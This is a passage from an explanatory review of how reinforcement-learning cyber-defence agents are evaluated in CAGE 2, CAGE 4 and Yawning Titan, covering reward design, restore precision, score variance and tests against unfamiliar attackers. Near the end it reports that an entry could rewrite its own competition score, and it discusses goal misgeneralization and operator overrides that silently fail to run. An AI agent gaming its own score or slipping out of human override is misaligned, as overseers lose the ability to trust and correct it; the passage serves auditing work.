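A good average can conceal a few disastrous episodes. Bates and colleagues also report conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst cases. For a return X, where low values are bad,

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the value below which a fraction α of the results fall. They set α to 0.05. For the ground truth score, where high values are bad, the equivalent is the average of the highest 5%. Suppose a defender has one compromised machine in 950 episodes and twenty in the other 50. Its mean score is 1.95, but its CVaR is 20.

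In Yawning Titan with decoys available, the sparse positive-negative reward had the best mean score across all network sizes and orders of moves, at 2.00. The sparse positive reward was second at 2.69. The complex dense and dense negative rewards scored 6.21 and 6.29, and the sparse negative reward was last at 10.29. The worst-case averages were in the same order and only slightly higher.

The MiniCAGE results are more mixed. The table gives the ground truth scores along with average counts per 100-step episode.

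| Reward | Mean score | Worst 5% | All Restores | Restores of user machines | Decoys | Disruptions of operational server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 7.5 | 0.28 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 75.2 | 62.9 | 7.2 | 2.56 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 28.6 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 4.93 |
| Standard CAGE 2 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 85.6 | 16.3 | 5.7 | 0.03 |

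The sparse positive reward had the best mean, though its 95% confidence interval of 1.24 to 1.34 slightly overlaps the standard reward's 1.31 to 1.51. The standard reward did clearly better in the worst cases. Defenders trained with it also let the attacker disrupt the operational server about a ninth as often. According to the paper's summary, well-chosen sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies, which is true of the Yawning Titan results but not of these.

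Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might fix the bad cases. They also say the surest way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice the enterprise machines and keep the attacker busy there, a strategy they consider untenable for a real organisation.

### Why a penalty for Restore did not prevent restoring

Defenders trained on the standard reward restored a machine on about 86 steps in 100, even though they lost a point for every Restore. Defenders trained on the sparse positive reward, which has no such penalty, did so on only 66 steps in 100.

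Bates and colleagues explain that the standard reward penalises a compromised user machine so lightly that it biases the defender towards restoring only the more valuable machines. But the attacker has to pass through the user machines to reach the servers, so a defender that tolerates it there has to keep removing it from machines deeper in the network. Defenders trained with this reward restored enterprise machines 57 times per episode, and the attacker gained full control of one about 22 times. Under the sparse positive reward, the defender earns its point only while it holds the attacker in the user subnet. Defenders trained with that reward restored enterprise machines three times per episode and rarely needed to do more.

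An auditor reading the standard reward could have predicted the preference for restoring servers. The high number of restores is harder to predict, and the reward does not make it inevitable. These defenders averaged −0.99 per step, or about −99 per episode, and roughly 86 of those points were penalties for their own restores. Foley and colleagues' SR subagent averaged −12.95 against the same attacker in episodes of the same length. Kiely and colleagues list a competition entry trained with PPO alone that averaged about −17. Each Restore carries a one-point penalty, so those two agents averaged at most about 13 and 17 restores per episode.

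MiniCAGE differs from the competition software in its bug fixes, so the comparison is not exact. But Bates and colleagues used default training settings and say that tuning might improve the results. Much of the heavy restoring probably happened because training had settled on a poor policy, which would make the penalties only partly to blame.

Restoring machines 66 times is also hardly sparing. Nearly 63 of those restores fell on the five user machines, or about one reset per machine every eight steps. A low count doesn't prove good judgement either, since the sparse negative reward produced the fewest restores and its defenders were the worst at keeping the attacker out. Judging whether each restore was warranted requires knowing the true state when the defender acted.

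The Yawning Titan counts depend even more on who moves first. When the attacker did, defenders trained with either reward that had a positive term restored a machine on all 100 steps. Those trained with the complex dense reward, which has a half-point penalty, restored 81 times. When the defender moved first, the sparse positive defenders placed decoys on 99 steps and hardly ever restored anything, because a decoy could stop the attack before it succeeded. When the order was random, the sparse positive defenders restored 59 times, compared with 81 for those trained with the complex dense reward.

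The sparse positive reward led to restraint where a less disruptive action earned the point at least as reliably as Restore. But the reward did not discourage agents from also restoring machines on quiet steps when Restore was the reliable way to earn the point. An auditor who wants a defender to leave healthy machines alone would still have to test for that directly.

### When the sparse rewards failed

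A defender learns from the sparse negative reward only when the entire network falls or, in MiniCAGE, when the attacker disrupts the operational server. These events become rarer as the defender improves, so it has less to learn from.

The sparse positive reward also failed in a less obvious case, when the defender moved first and had no decoys. The attacker could always take a machine after the defender moved, so, as *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) points out, the defender could earn its point only on the 10% of steps when the attacker did nothing. With 50 machines, this reward led to an average ground truth score of 12.68, compared with 8.30 for the dense negative reward. Only 2 of its 25 training runs found the best possible policy. Adding decoys, with the same reward and number of machines, raised this to 23 of 25.

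Random ordering is the most realistic of the three orders, since real attackers don't take turns, but most training runs on the 50-machine network failed under it. Even with decoys, agents trained with the sparse positive reward left an average of 27 machines compromised, and those trained with dense rewards left about 32.

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default if the reward matches the goal and the agent encounters it often enough. They add that sparse rewards work in this setting partly because each episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network. A defender called in to recover a network that an attacker already controls would start far from the state that earns the reward.

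They also want evaluators to look beyond mean return. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* likewise recommends recording which machines the defender acts on and how its actions are distributed, but it isn't independent support because it shares two authors with this experiment. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) goes beyond mean return by plotting action counts for defenders trained with different decoy penalties.

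### Three servers outside the reward

The other experiment concerns harm that the reward does not measure. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues at the US software company Kitware modified CAGE 2 so that its network included an authentication server, a database server and a web server, then removed these three from the reward. An attacker could take the database for the whole episode without the defender losing a point, but as the formula is written, the defender would still lose a point for restoring it.

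To measure the neglect, Mujtaba and colleagues adapted a score from *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025). The servers come from that paper's example of a payroll system, where employees log in, submit their hours and collect payslips. The score covers three security goals. In the adapted version, confidentiality (keeping data from people who shouldn't see it) depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) depends on the authentication and web servers, and availability (keeping services running for legitimate users) depends on all three servers.

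Let N_j(t) be 1 if the attacker successfully disrupts server j at step t, and 0 otherwise. The loss, which both papers call the resilience drop, is

ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ cost(i, j) Σₜ N_j(t),

where i runs over the three goals and j over the servers that each goal depends on. Mujtaba and colleagues weight confidentiality at 0.6 and the others at 0.2 each, with equal costs. One successful attack therefore counts 1.0 on the authentication server, 0.8 on the database and 0.4 on the web server. Cadet and colleagues divide the total by the largest possible loss, so that a result of 1 means the attacker disrupted the authentication server at every step.

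For an auditor, the most useful comparison is with a defender that only monitors the network. Against an attacker that wanders the network looking for the three servers, the monitoring agent averaged a reward of −3,199 over 200 steps. The defender trained with PPO averaged −588, so it had learned a lot about protecting the machines included in its reward. On the three servers, however, its loss was 0.61, the same as the monitoring agent's.

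Against attackers that went straight for the servers, the trained defender did barely better than the monitoring agent, with losses of 0.83 versus 0.85, 0.66 versus 0.68, and 0.63 versus 0.65 in the three cases. In the base network, the attacker used for training switched at random between machines that counted towards the reward and the three servers, so the defender had met attacks on the servers but had no incentive to stop them.

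Anyone reading the reward would have suspected this result, but it still had to be measured, because a defender that stopped intruders early might have protected the servers incidentally. Mujtaba and colleagues knew which servers to check because they had removed them from the reward. The same method would work for any machine an organisation cares about, as long as somebody thinks to list it.

### Mixing in a policy that protects the servers

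Mujtaba and colleagues also tried to correct the neglect without retraining. Their method, test-time policy shaping, builds on the group's earlier work with text games in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025). It combines the trained policy with one that favours actions protecting a chosen security goal:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o).

Here o is the observation, a is an action, and α is the weight of the protective policy. The protective policy scores each action by how much it would help the goal and gives higher-scoring actions higher probability. If the trained policy would restore the database with probability 0.02 and the protective policy would do so with probability 0.60, then α = 0.5 gives a combined probability of 0.31.

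The adaptive version sets α to 1 when any relevant server is under attack and to 0 otherwise. It responds a step late because the defender must first observe the damage. For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues also retrained defenders with a bonus for protective actions. These are the results on 16 machines against the wandering attacker, with confidentiality as the goal.

| Defender | Reward | Loss on the three servers |
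|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained on the reward alone (α = 0) | −588 | 0.61 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | −991 | 0.29 |
| Protective policy only (α = 1) | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with the largest bonus | −723 | 0.27 |

Raising α from 0 to 0.5 removes most of the avoidable loss and gives up about 400 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 gives up another 2,657 points and reduces the loss by only 0.02. The curve bends in the same way on larger networks. The paper places the bend at α between about 0.65 and 0.79, but its text and a figure caption contradict each other about which attacker has the higher values, so an operator should not take a setting directly from it.

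At α = 1 the defender earns a lower reward than the agent that does nothing. Restore penalties can account for at most 200 points of the 449-point difference in a 200-step episode. The attacker must have done more damage to other machines, perhaps because it had more time for them once the defender kept it off the authentication server and the database.

### Larger networks and unfamiliar attackers

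The neglect did not depend on the size of the network. On networks of 31, 46 and 61 machines, the defender trained on the reward alone had losses of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.61, all within 0.03 of the monitoring agent's losses.

Mujtaba and colleagues report that the mixed policies stayed "aligned" at every size, with scores of about 0.5 for α = 0.5 and 1.0 for α = 1. But this score is the fraction of steps on which the defender chose a protective action, so it doesn't measure how much damage the action prevented. With integrity as the goal and 61 machines, α = 1 had a perfect alignment score but the same loss, 0.61, as the defender that ignored the servers. This is probably because integrity doesn't cover the database, where each successful attack counts 0.8. Penalties also rose steeply. With availability as the goal, α = 1 on 61 machines averaged −47,764, about five times worse than monitoring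 alone.

None of the defenders had trained against the attackers that went straight for the servers. With 16 machines and confidentiality as the goal, the loss fell from 0.83 to 0.28 for the equal mixture, 0.17 for the adaptive version and 0.01 for the agent retrained with the largest bonus. These attackers took a more direct route but used the same kinds of action as the others, so the result is little evidence about new techniques. When an attacker ignored the three servers, the adaptive defender kept nearly all of its original reward.

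An organisation that used any of these mixtures would need to audit the combined agent, because the protective policy can make an action likely even if the trained policy almost never took it.

### Different defenders from the same reward

The retrained agents did well on the small network, but the same bonus for protecting the servers stopped working on larger ones. With availability as the goal, defenders trained with the largest bonus had a loss of 0.01 on 16 machines, 0.02 on 31, 0.48 on 46 and 0.61 on 61. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the agents on the largest network learned nothing from the bonus because it became too rare or too diluted among the many other states and actions. An auditor who saw that bonus in the reward would have wrongly expected the trained defender to protect the servers on that network.

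Bates and colleagues found that training runs differing only in their random starting points could give different results. On 50 machines with decoys and random ordering, the sparse positive-negative reward gave an average score of 18.04 over 25 runs, while the best run scored 0.94. The average is therefore weak evidence about any one defender, and an auditor should test the exact policy the organisation intends to use.

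They also subtracted one point from the sparse positive reward at every step, so that the defender received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. Because episodes have a fixed length, this changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. On ten machines, without decoys and with the defender moving first, 10 of 25 runs found the best policy under the original reward, and 20 of 25 found it under the shifted one.

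They traced this kind of sensitivity to a detail of the PPO software, which applied one size limit to both the policy updates and the updates to its estimates of future reward. When the estimates needed large corrections, the limit shrank the policy updates too. After they separated the two sets of updates and tuned some settings, all 25 runs succeeded under both rewards.

Even a defender with a perfect score may have learned a goal other than the one the reward describes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal, because some feature of the training environment had always accompanied the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can produce such an agent if situations where the two goals call for different actions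 are rare enough. It proposes training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result, which helps only if the simulator can generate those situations.

In the Yawning Titan experiments, the most successful defenders may have learned only to keep resetting the machine where the attacker always entered. When the attacker moved first, these defenders restored a machine on every step. A defender that had learned to find and remove intruders could have achieved the same score, and the published counts don't record which machine each Restore targeted. Testing the same defenders with a different entry point, without retraining them, would show which strategy they had learned.

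## Were the defender's restores warranted? An audit of CAGE Challenge 4

The restore counts from the MiniCAGE experiment don't show how many of the restored machines had an intruder on them. The script that scores CAGE 4 entries wouldn't show this either, because it leaves out the network's true state. Rice and colleagues, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, built a recorder that captures the true state and ran the two defenders that later CAGE 4 research uses as baselines. They had set out to measure how much a supervisor adds to a learned defender, but first had to work out what the benchmark's scores measure.

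### The two reference defenders

KEEP consists of five separately trained agents, each of which treats its part of the network as a graph of connected machines. This helps because CAGE 4 generates a new network for every episode, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each subnet. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which describes KEEP, says the system finished fifth in the competition and was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. H-MARL Expert, which appeared after the competition, divides the work among sub-policies for tasks such as investigating and recovering machines. Its score would have placed it third.

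Researchers compare their own defenders with these two because both have published code and trained weights. The four entries that beat KEEP released neither, so the baselines are not the highest-scoring defenders.

Rice and colleagues first checked that they could reproduce the published scores. They ran each defender four times, with 100 episodes and a different random seed in each run.

| Defender | Published score | Reproduced mean | 95% interval |
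|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

Both published scores fall inside the intervals. For scale, a defender that does nothing averages −6,592.68. An auditor needs a check like this at the start, because otherwise odd behaviour might come from a different software version or the wrong weights.

### Two ways to score a restore

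To check whether restores were proportionate, an auditor can log each one, look up whether the machine had an intruder on it, look up what evidence the defender had about that machine, and count. This gives two versions of recovery precision, the share of restores that were correct. For N completed restores,

P_true = (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ and P_evidence = (1/N) Σᵢ Eᵢ.

Cᵢ is 1 if an intruder had a session on the machine in the step before restore i finished, and 0 otherwise. Eᵢ is 1 if the defender's observations had flagged the machine since the defender last restored it or removed malware from it, and 0 otherwise. H-MARL's developers had already published a precision based on Cᵢ. Rice and colleagues constructed the one based on Eᵢ. CAGE 4 reports each alert only once, so they had to rebuild the list of flagged machines from the defender's past observations.

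Suppose a defender restores 40 machines. Of these, 18 had an intruder and 30 had raised an alert. Its precision is 18/40, or 45%, against the true state and 30/40, or 75%, against the evidence.

The 45% figure shows that the defender wasted more than half of its restores, but it doesn't explain why. If the evidence figure is much higher, as it is here, many of the wasted restores followed false or outdated alerts, which points to poor information. A low evidence figure points to a defender that restores too readily, because it reset machines without any sign of trouble on them. This defender has some of both problems, since a quarter of its restores followed no alert.

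The two percentages do not fix how the categories overlap. One possibility is this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder present | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Machine clean | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Better sensors might have prevented the 14 restores of clean machines that had raised an alert, but would not have prevented the 8 restores of clean machines with no alert. The 2 restores that hit an intruder without an alert did so by luck and still count as aggressive. An auditor should publish the count for each of the four combinations of alert and intruder, because the separate totals for alerts and intruders are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 10 restores that had neither.

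### KEEP's restores

KEEP completed 77.1 restores per episode against the standard attacker. Its precision was 45.6% against the true state and 71.6% against the evidence, so in each episode it restored clean machines about 42 times and machines with no flag about 22 times.

Rice and colleagues report the two percentages but not their overlap. The arithmetic from the example shows that at least 26% of KEEP's restores, or 20 per episode, must have followed a flag on a clean machine. Poor information therefore explains a good part of the waste. The 22 unflagged restores may have been heavy-handed, but KEEP treats the network as a graph, so it may have made some of them in response to an alert on a neighbouring machine.

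At any given step, 18.9% of the machines that KEEP's agents could restore had an intruder on them, so a defender choosing machines at random would be correct about 19% of the time. KEEP's restores were correct more than twice as often. Its Removes, the milder action, were correct only 24.1% of the time, not much better than chance.

Precision is also hard to compare across tests because it depends on the base rate. The same random defender would score 50% on a network where half the machines had intruders, though its judgement would be no better. On a network with no attacker, any defender that restored a machine would score zero, whether it did so once or a thousand times. Tests without an attacker, like the one QinetiQ ran, should therefore report the number of restores rather than precision.

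### What the two scores leave out

The evidence score is lenient. A flag stays on a machine until the defender acts on it, so an alert from 400 steps ago counts as much as one from the previous step. Some alerts are also false by design. Each action by an ordinary user has a 1% chance of looking malicious, according to *CAGE Challenge 4*, the official guide from TTCP, the defence partnership behind the competition. If the users of 70 machines acted on every step, they would cause about 350 false alerts in one episode.

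Rice and colleagues tested how well the flags indicate intrusions, using runs in which a simple rule supervised KEEP. Against the standard attacker, 38.0% of machines had a flag at any given step, but only 28.5% of those had an intruder, compared with about 21% of all machines. The flags also missed nearly half of the intrusions. A defender that is slow to deal with flagged machines accumulates more of them, so each later restore is more likely to count as justified. KEEP's 71.6% may also be too high because the reconstruction behind it sometimes counted the result of the agent's own previous action as evidence.

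An auditor judging whether restores were proportionate would want a stricter test than a single unconfirmed alert. One of the study's hand-written defenders follows a rule that could serve as that test. It analyses a machine after the first alert and restores it only after a second alert or when a file on it proves malicious. The share of KEEP's restores that met this standard would be more informative than the share that followed any flag.

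The true-state score has its own gaps. It treats a Restore as correct even if a Remove would have evicted the intruder. It also uses the machine's state just before the restore finishes, three steps after the defender chose it. An intruder may arrive or leave in that time, so a test of the defender's judgement should use the state at the time of the decision.

Small timing errors can ruin the result. In their first attempt, Rice and colleagues read the true state after each restore had finished. By then every successful restore had removed the intruder, so KEEP appeared to have wiped a clean machine, and its measured precision was a fraction of one percent. An auditor who trusted that number would have rejected the defender because of a logging error.

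### Orders that the simulator drops but charges for

A more serious trap comes from how CAGE 4 handles actions that last several steps, such as the five-step Restore. TTCP says that agents "must wait until their action is completed" before starting another, but the simulator doesn't enforce this. If an agent gives a new order before its previous action finishes, the simulator discards the order without raising an error or queuing it, and records that the agent slept. It still deducts one point if the discarded order was a Restore.

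If an agent orders a Restore and repeats the order four times while the first is still running, the simulator resets one machine but deducts five points. An auditor would therefore count five restores from the agent's orders or from the score, but only one from the completed actions.

The standard observation doesn't include whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers added code that checks this and holds back new orders while the agent is busy. Rice and colleagues measured the effect of that code by switching it off without changing the trained weights. The table gives averages per episode.

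| Defender | Busy check | Score | Restores ordered | Orders dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | On | −187.32 | 77.5 | 0 |
| KEEP | Off | −286.90 | 180.9 | 102.6 |
| H-MARL Expert | On | −136.43 | 37.2 | 0 |
| H-MARL Expert | Off | −282.41 | 183.2 | 146.0 |

The scores with the check on differ slightly from the reproduced means because each comes from a single run. For H-MARL Expert, the two versions carried out exactly the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes, so nothing different happened on the network. Yet the score became more than twice as bad, and the number of restores ordered rose almost fivefold.

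The dropped orders may still matter, because software on a live network might queue a defender's orders instead of dropping them. A defender that had learned to repeat itself would then wipe the same machine several times. An audit therefore needs to count both completed actions, which are the right measure of harm in the simulator, and orders, which are a better guide to what the policy might do elsewhere.

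Penalising the wasted orders during training did not get rid of them. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch without the check, using four random seeds. Each restore sent to a busy agent lost a point, yet the agents were still sending 152 of them per episode after 400 updates, down from 261 after the first 100. The agents could not see when they were busy, which must have made it harder to learn to avoid these orders.

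Human overrides can be lost in the same way. In tests with a more destructive attacker, a scripted supervisor ordered restores whether or not the agents were busy. Only 60.5% of its orders took effect on KEEP and 35.8% on H-MARL Expert. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, about 99% took effect on both. Rice and colleagues had thought from the first result that H-MARL Expert was much harder to direct than KEEP, but most of that difference went away once the supervisor waited. Anyone testing whether operators can overrule a defender should check that their commands ran.

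### A more accurate rule with a much worse score

The penalty for dropped orders explains the oddest comparison in the study. The researchers wrote a rule that reads the true state and orders a Restore only on a machine that has an intruder. When an agent has no such machine, KEEP acts as usual. In this combined system, 65.2% of restores were correct, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone, measured the same way. The figure is below 100% because KEEP still made about a third of the restores.

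Yet the combined system scored −520.29, about 333 points worse than KEEP alone, and beat KEEP in only 1 of 100 episodes. The rule had given about 402 orders per episode, of which only 74 took effect. When the researchers made the rule wait until each agent was free, the system carried out exactly the same actions, but its score rose by 327 points to −192.84. That is too close to KEEP's −187.32 to say which is better.

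A real defender could not have reached the 65.2%, because the rule knew exactly where the intruders were. But the comparison shows that a system can have higher precision than another and still score lower. An auditor who ranked the two systems by score would have judged the one with the better-aimed restores to be far worse, entirely because of orders that never ran.

Precision is also easy to misreport. H-MARL's developers published a figure of 73% for H-MARL Expert, and Rice and colleagues got 75.4% when they ran the developers' script. These figures can't be compared directly with KEEP's 45.6%, because they count Removes as well as Restores. KEEP scores 33.3% when its Removes are included, and perhaps less under H-MARL's exact rules, which also count some Removes as wrong when an intruder is present. Another paper, on the defender ACDZero, reports 61% for KEEP and 71% for ACDZero without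 defining a correct restore. KEEP can score 45.6% or 71.6% depending on the definition, so the paper's two figures don't show which defender has better judgement.

### The price of a restore

Even without dropped orders, penalties for restores, which reset machines, make up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's. The two defenders are 50.9 points apart, and 40.3 of those points come from KEEP's extra restores. Someone comparing only the scores might wrongly conclude that KEEP lets attackers do much more damage.

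The score can hide heavy-handedness just as easily. A defender that loses 100 points to restores and 50 to everything else gets the same total as one that restores half as often, losing 50 points to restores and 100 to everything else.

How bad this looks depends on the price. If a defender orders N restores per episode and scores S₀ before the charge, then at a price of c points per restore its score is

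S(c) = S₀ − cN.

For KEEP, S₀ is −109.86 and N is 77.46. For H-MARL Expert, they are −99.23 and 37.20. H-MARL Expert therefore scores 10.6 points higher than KEEP with no restore penalty, 50.9 points higher with a penalty of one point per restore, and 212 points higher with a penalty of five, although the defenders' behaviour is identical in all three cases. A different penalty during training would probably have produced different policies, but an organisation can use the formula to rescore a finished defender under a different restore penalty.

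There is little reason to treat the one-point penalty as an accurate measure of the disruption a restore causes. TTCP's penalty tables omit it, although the simulator's code describes it as a flat penalty for downtime. It looks like a convention carried over from CAGE 2, where Restore was also the only defensive action with a penalty, as Claypoole and colleagues note.

The penalties for users' lost work also apply while a machine is being restored, so they measure some disruption separately from the flat charge for restoring. In the operational zone of a network with an active mission, each failed piece of work carries a 10-point penalty, so a five-step restore could add up to 50 points. At headquarters, it could add up to 5. The flat charge adds one point in both places. Neither the penalties nor the flat charge includes lost files or the time staff spend getting a real server working again.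 An organisation should take the number of restores for each machine from the simulator and estimate for itself how much disruption each one would cause.

### How much of a score is chance

KEEP draws its actions at random. CAGE 4's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for these draws, so the same defender gets a different score on each run.

To see how much this matters, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 starting networks. Scores for the same network varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points from one run to another. Differences between networks added a standard deviation of only 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from KEEP's own draws is therefore

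59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%,

with a 95% interval of 71.6% to 99.8%. This includes everything that follows from a draw, such as an attacker taking a different route because KEEP restored one machine and not another. A few volatile episodes contribute heavily, and without the five most variable ones the share falls to 72.0%.

An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries in the competition were 4.65 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, we can't tell from the leaderboard which was better. In the four runs of KEEP, the best and worst averages differed by 14.9 points with no change to the defender. An auditor who retrained a defender to restore less often, then saw a 10-point improvement in a single run, would not know whether the retraining had helped. Running the old version several times first would show how much its scores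 and restore counts vary by chance.

Removing the randomness from KEEP, so that it always took its most probable action, lowered its average from −187.32 to −552.22. An operator might still prefer that mode because it is more predictable, but an auditor would learn little about how it behaves from testing the random version. The auditor therefore has to test whichever mode the organisation will use.

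Retraining adds more variation, as it did in the reward experiments. Rice and colleagues trained three new versions of KEEP with a repaired copy of its training code, changing only the random seed. The new versions averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, a spread several times wider than the interval for the published weights.

### Five things to disclose

Rice and colleagues read five published tables of CAGE 4 results, dated from 2024 to 2026, and found that none gave enough information to make its numbers comparable with another's. They ask anyone who publishes a result to state the following:

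1. The artefact: the size and cryptographic hash of the trained weights, the version of the code, and whether the weights are the released ones or a retrained copy.
2. Sampling and spread: whether the agent draws its actions at random, the seeds for both the network and the policy, the number of episodes, and what any "±" figure measures.
3. The criterion and scenario: what the score counts, on which version of the challenge, and, for a precision, what makes an action correct.
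4. The adversary: which attacker the defender faced.
5. Counting: whether the totals are of orders or completed actions, where they come from, how many restores per episode the defender ordered and completed, and whether all of its orders went through the part of the simulator that applies the charge.

The fifth item would explain a discrepancy in one of the tables. A paper on a defender called HC-MARL lists about 232 restores per episode but reports a score of −146.2 for the same design. At a penalty of one point each, the restores alone would have brought the score down to about −232. Either the score leaves out this penalty, or the defender restored far less often in the runs that produced the score.

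A buyer could ask a vendor for all five items without seeing inside the defender. But the buyer would still be relying on the vendor's records, and CAGE 4 gives a reason to be cautious about those. According to an open report on the simulator's issue tracker, the official script adds up the rewards returned by each entrant's own code, so an entry could rewrite its own score. That would plainly be evasive behaviour, and the policy wouldn't need to have learned anything. The audit gives no example of an entrant doing this. An auditor can rule it out by taking the rewards and the true state directly from the simulator. Rice and colleagues also recommend that the official script record both at each step.

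### How far the findings reach

The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Its authors used a language model to help write the text and the analysis scripts, which makes outside checking more valuable than usual. They have released the recordings and code needed for such a check.

The audit covers one simulator and two defenders, and only KEEP has both kinds of precision. The problem with dropped orders can't occur in CAGE 2, where every action finishes in a single step, but it may occur in other simulators. An auditor could find out in a few minutes by ordering two restores in a row and checking what ran and what penalty the simulator applied.

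The precision figures for KEEP also come from a single scripted attacker. Against the more destructive attacker, KEEP's loss rose about sixfold, from 187 to 1,116 points, while penalties for restores fell from 41.4% of the total to 6.6%. KEEP still restored about 74 machines per episode, nearly the same number as against the first attacker, so the restore share fell only because other losses grew.

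## Attackers the defender never trained against: Trident and earlier generalisation tests

Most of the scores so far come from defenders facing an attacker they had trained against. A real intruder will behave differently, and may adjust after seeing how the defender responds. Researchers first tested defenders in unfamiliar conditions by making small changes to scripted attackers and networks, and have since begun training attackers to defeat a specific defender.

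### Altered networks and an unfamiliar attacker

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues entered six learned defenders in CAGE 2, all using PPO. Their paper *Beyond CAGE* (2022) tests these defenders under conditions that the competition did not include. Multi-Ensemble, which took second place, combines the votes of 37 trained models, and Ensemble combines those of seven. Tuned PPO is a single model. HPPO uses one policy to choose an action and another to choose its target. The two transfer-learning (TL) defenders trained on a series of attackers and episode lengths.

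The researchers built three altered networks. In the first, they swapped the names and operating systems of four user machines and changed the routes by which an attacker discovers new machines. In the second, they swapped two enterprise servers in the same way but left the routes alone. In the third, they only added routes from the user machines to the servers. Each score below is the sum of six average returns, one for each attacker (BLine and Meander) at each of three episode lengths.

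| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Ensemble | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| Transfer Learning | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| TL + Embedding | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| HPPO | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

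The best defender on the original network lost roughly three times as many points after either swap. Each bit of the CAGE 2 observation refers to a particular machine, so a policy learns what to do about the machine in that position, and after a swap it applies what it learned to a different machine. It may also deploy decoys that don't suit the machine's operating system. A hand-written defender that simply restores machines stayed within a few percentage points of its original score.

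The added routes did much less harm, and Wolk and colleagues consider them the most realistic of the three changes, since an organisation usually knows what its machines run but may not know every path between them.

They also wrote a new attacker, RandomMeander. The original Meander returns to a machine it has already exploited only if its latest attempt there failed. RandomMeander may exploit any machine it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already holds but also retakes ones the defender has cleaned. Against a defender that does nothing, RandomMeander is the weaker attacker: the defender averaged −794 over 100 steps, compared with −972 against Meander. Yet five of the six learned defenders did worse against RandomMeander, by between 10.9% and 64.5%.

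Tuned PPO had the largest drop, from −22.82 to −37.54, although it had coped best with the swapped user machines. An auditor therefore can't assume that a defender which tolerates a changed network will also tolerate a changed attacker. HPPO improved from −57.89 to −42.08, but its score against Meander had been by far the worst.

Unusually, Wolk and colleagues also counted restores of machines that had no intruder on them. The six defenders averaged only 0.23 to 0.60 of these per 100-step episode against BLine and Meander, the attackers used in training. The researchers did not count them against RandomMeander, so needless restores may account for some of the 15 extra points that Tuned PPO lost to that attacker.

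### Training best responses to a pool of opponents

Game theory offers a more systematic way to look for a defender's worst case. Let U(d, a) be the average return of defender d against attacker a. The worst case is

W(d) = minₐ U(d, a),

where the minimum runs over every possible attacker. A test against one script gives a single value of U, which may be far from the minimum.

A 2025 paper by Palmer and colleagues, *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, uses a method called double oracle. The method starts with small pools of defenders and attackers, and runs every defender against every attacker to fill in a table of average returns. It uses the table to compute an equilibrium, which is a mixture of defenders and a mixture of attackers such that neither side gains by changing its own mixture. It then trains a new attacker against the defenders' mixture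 and a new defender against the attackers' mixture. These new agents, called best responses, join the pools, and the process repeats until new agents no longer do better than the existing mixtures.

Here is an invented example with two defenders and two attackers.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | −10 | −90 |
| Defender 2 | −40 | −30 |

Someone who tested only against attacker 1 would choose defender 1, whose worst score in the table is −90. Defender 2 never scores below −40. At equilibrium, the defence uses defender 1 one time in nine and defender 2 otherwise, and averages about −37 whichever attacker in the table it faces. If a newly trained attacker then reduces that average to −60, testing against the old pool understated the danger by about 23 points, and the next round has to include the new attacker.

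An organisation that plans to field one fixed defender would want attackers trained against that defender. Even then, training rarely finds the attacker's best response, so the defender's worst case is at least as bad as the lowest return found and could be much worse.

### How Trident trains an attacker

Trident performs the attacker's half of one such round by holding a defender fixed and training an attacker to beat it. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues built the system (*TRIDENT*, 2026) because researchers almost always evaluate learned defenders against scripts that never adapt. They cite a 2026 review by McFadden and colleagues, *The pitfalls of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity*, which identifies the fixed attacker as one of the field's most common evaluation pitfalls. Foley, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis co-wrote the review, and their own CAGE 2 experiments relied on the challenge's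 scripted attackers.

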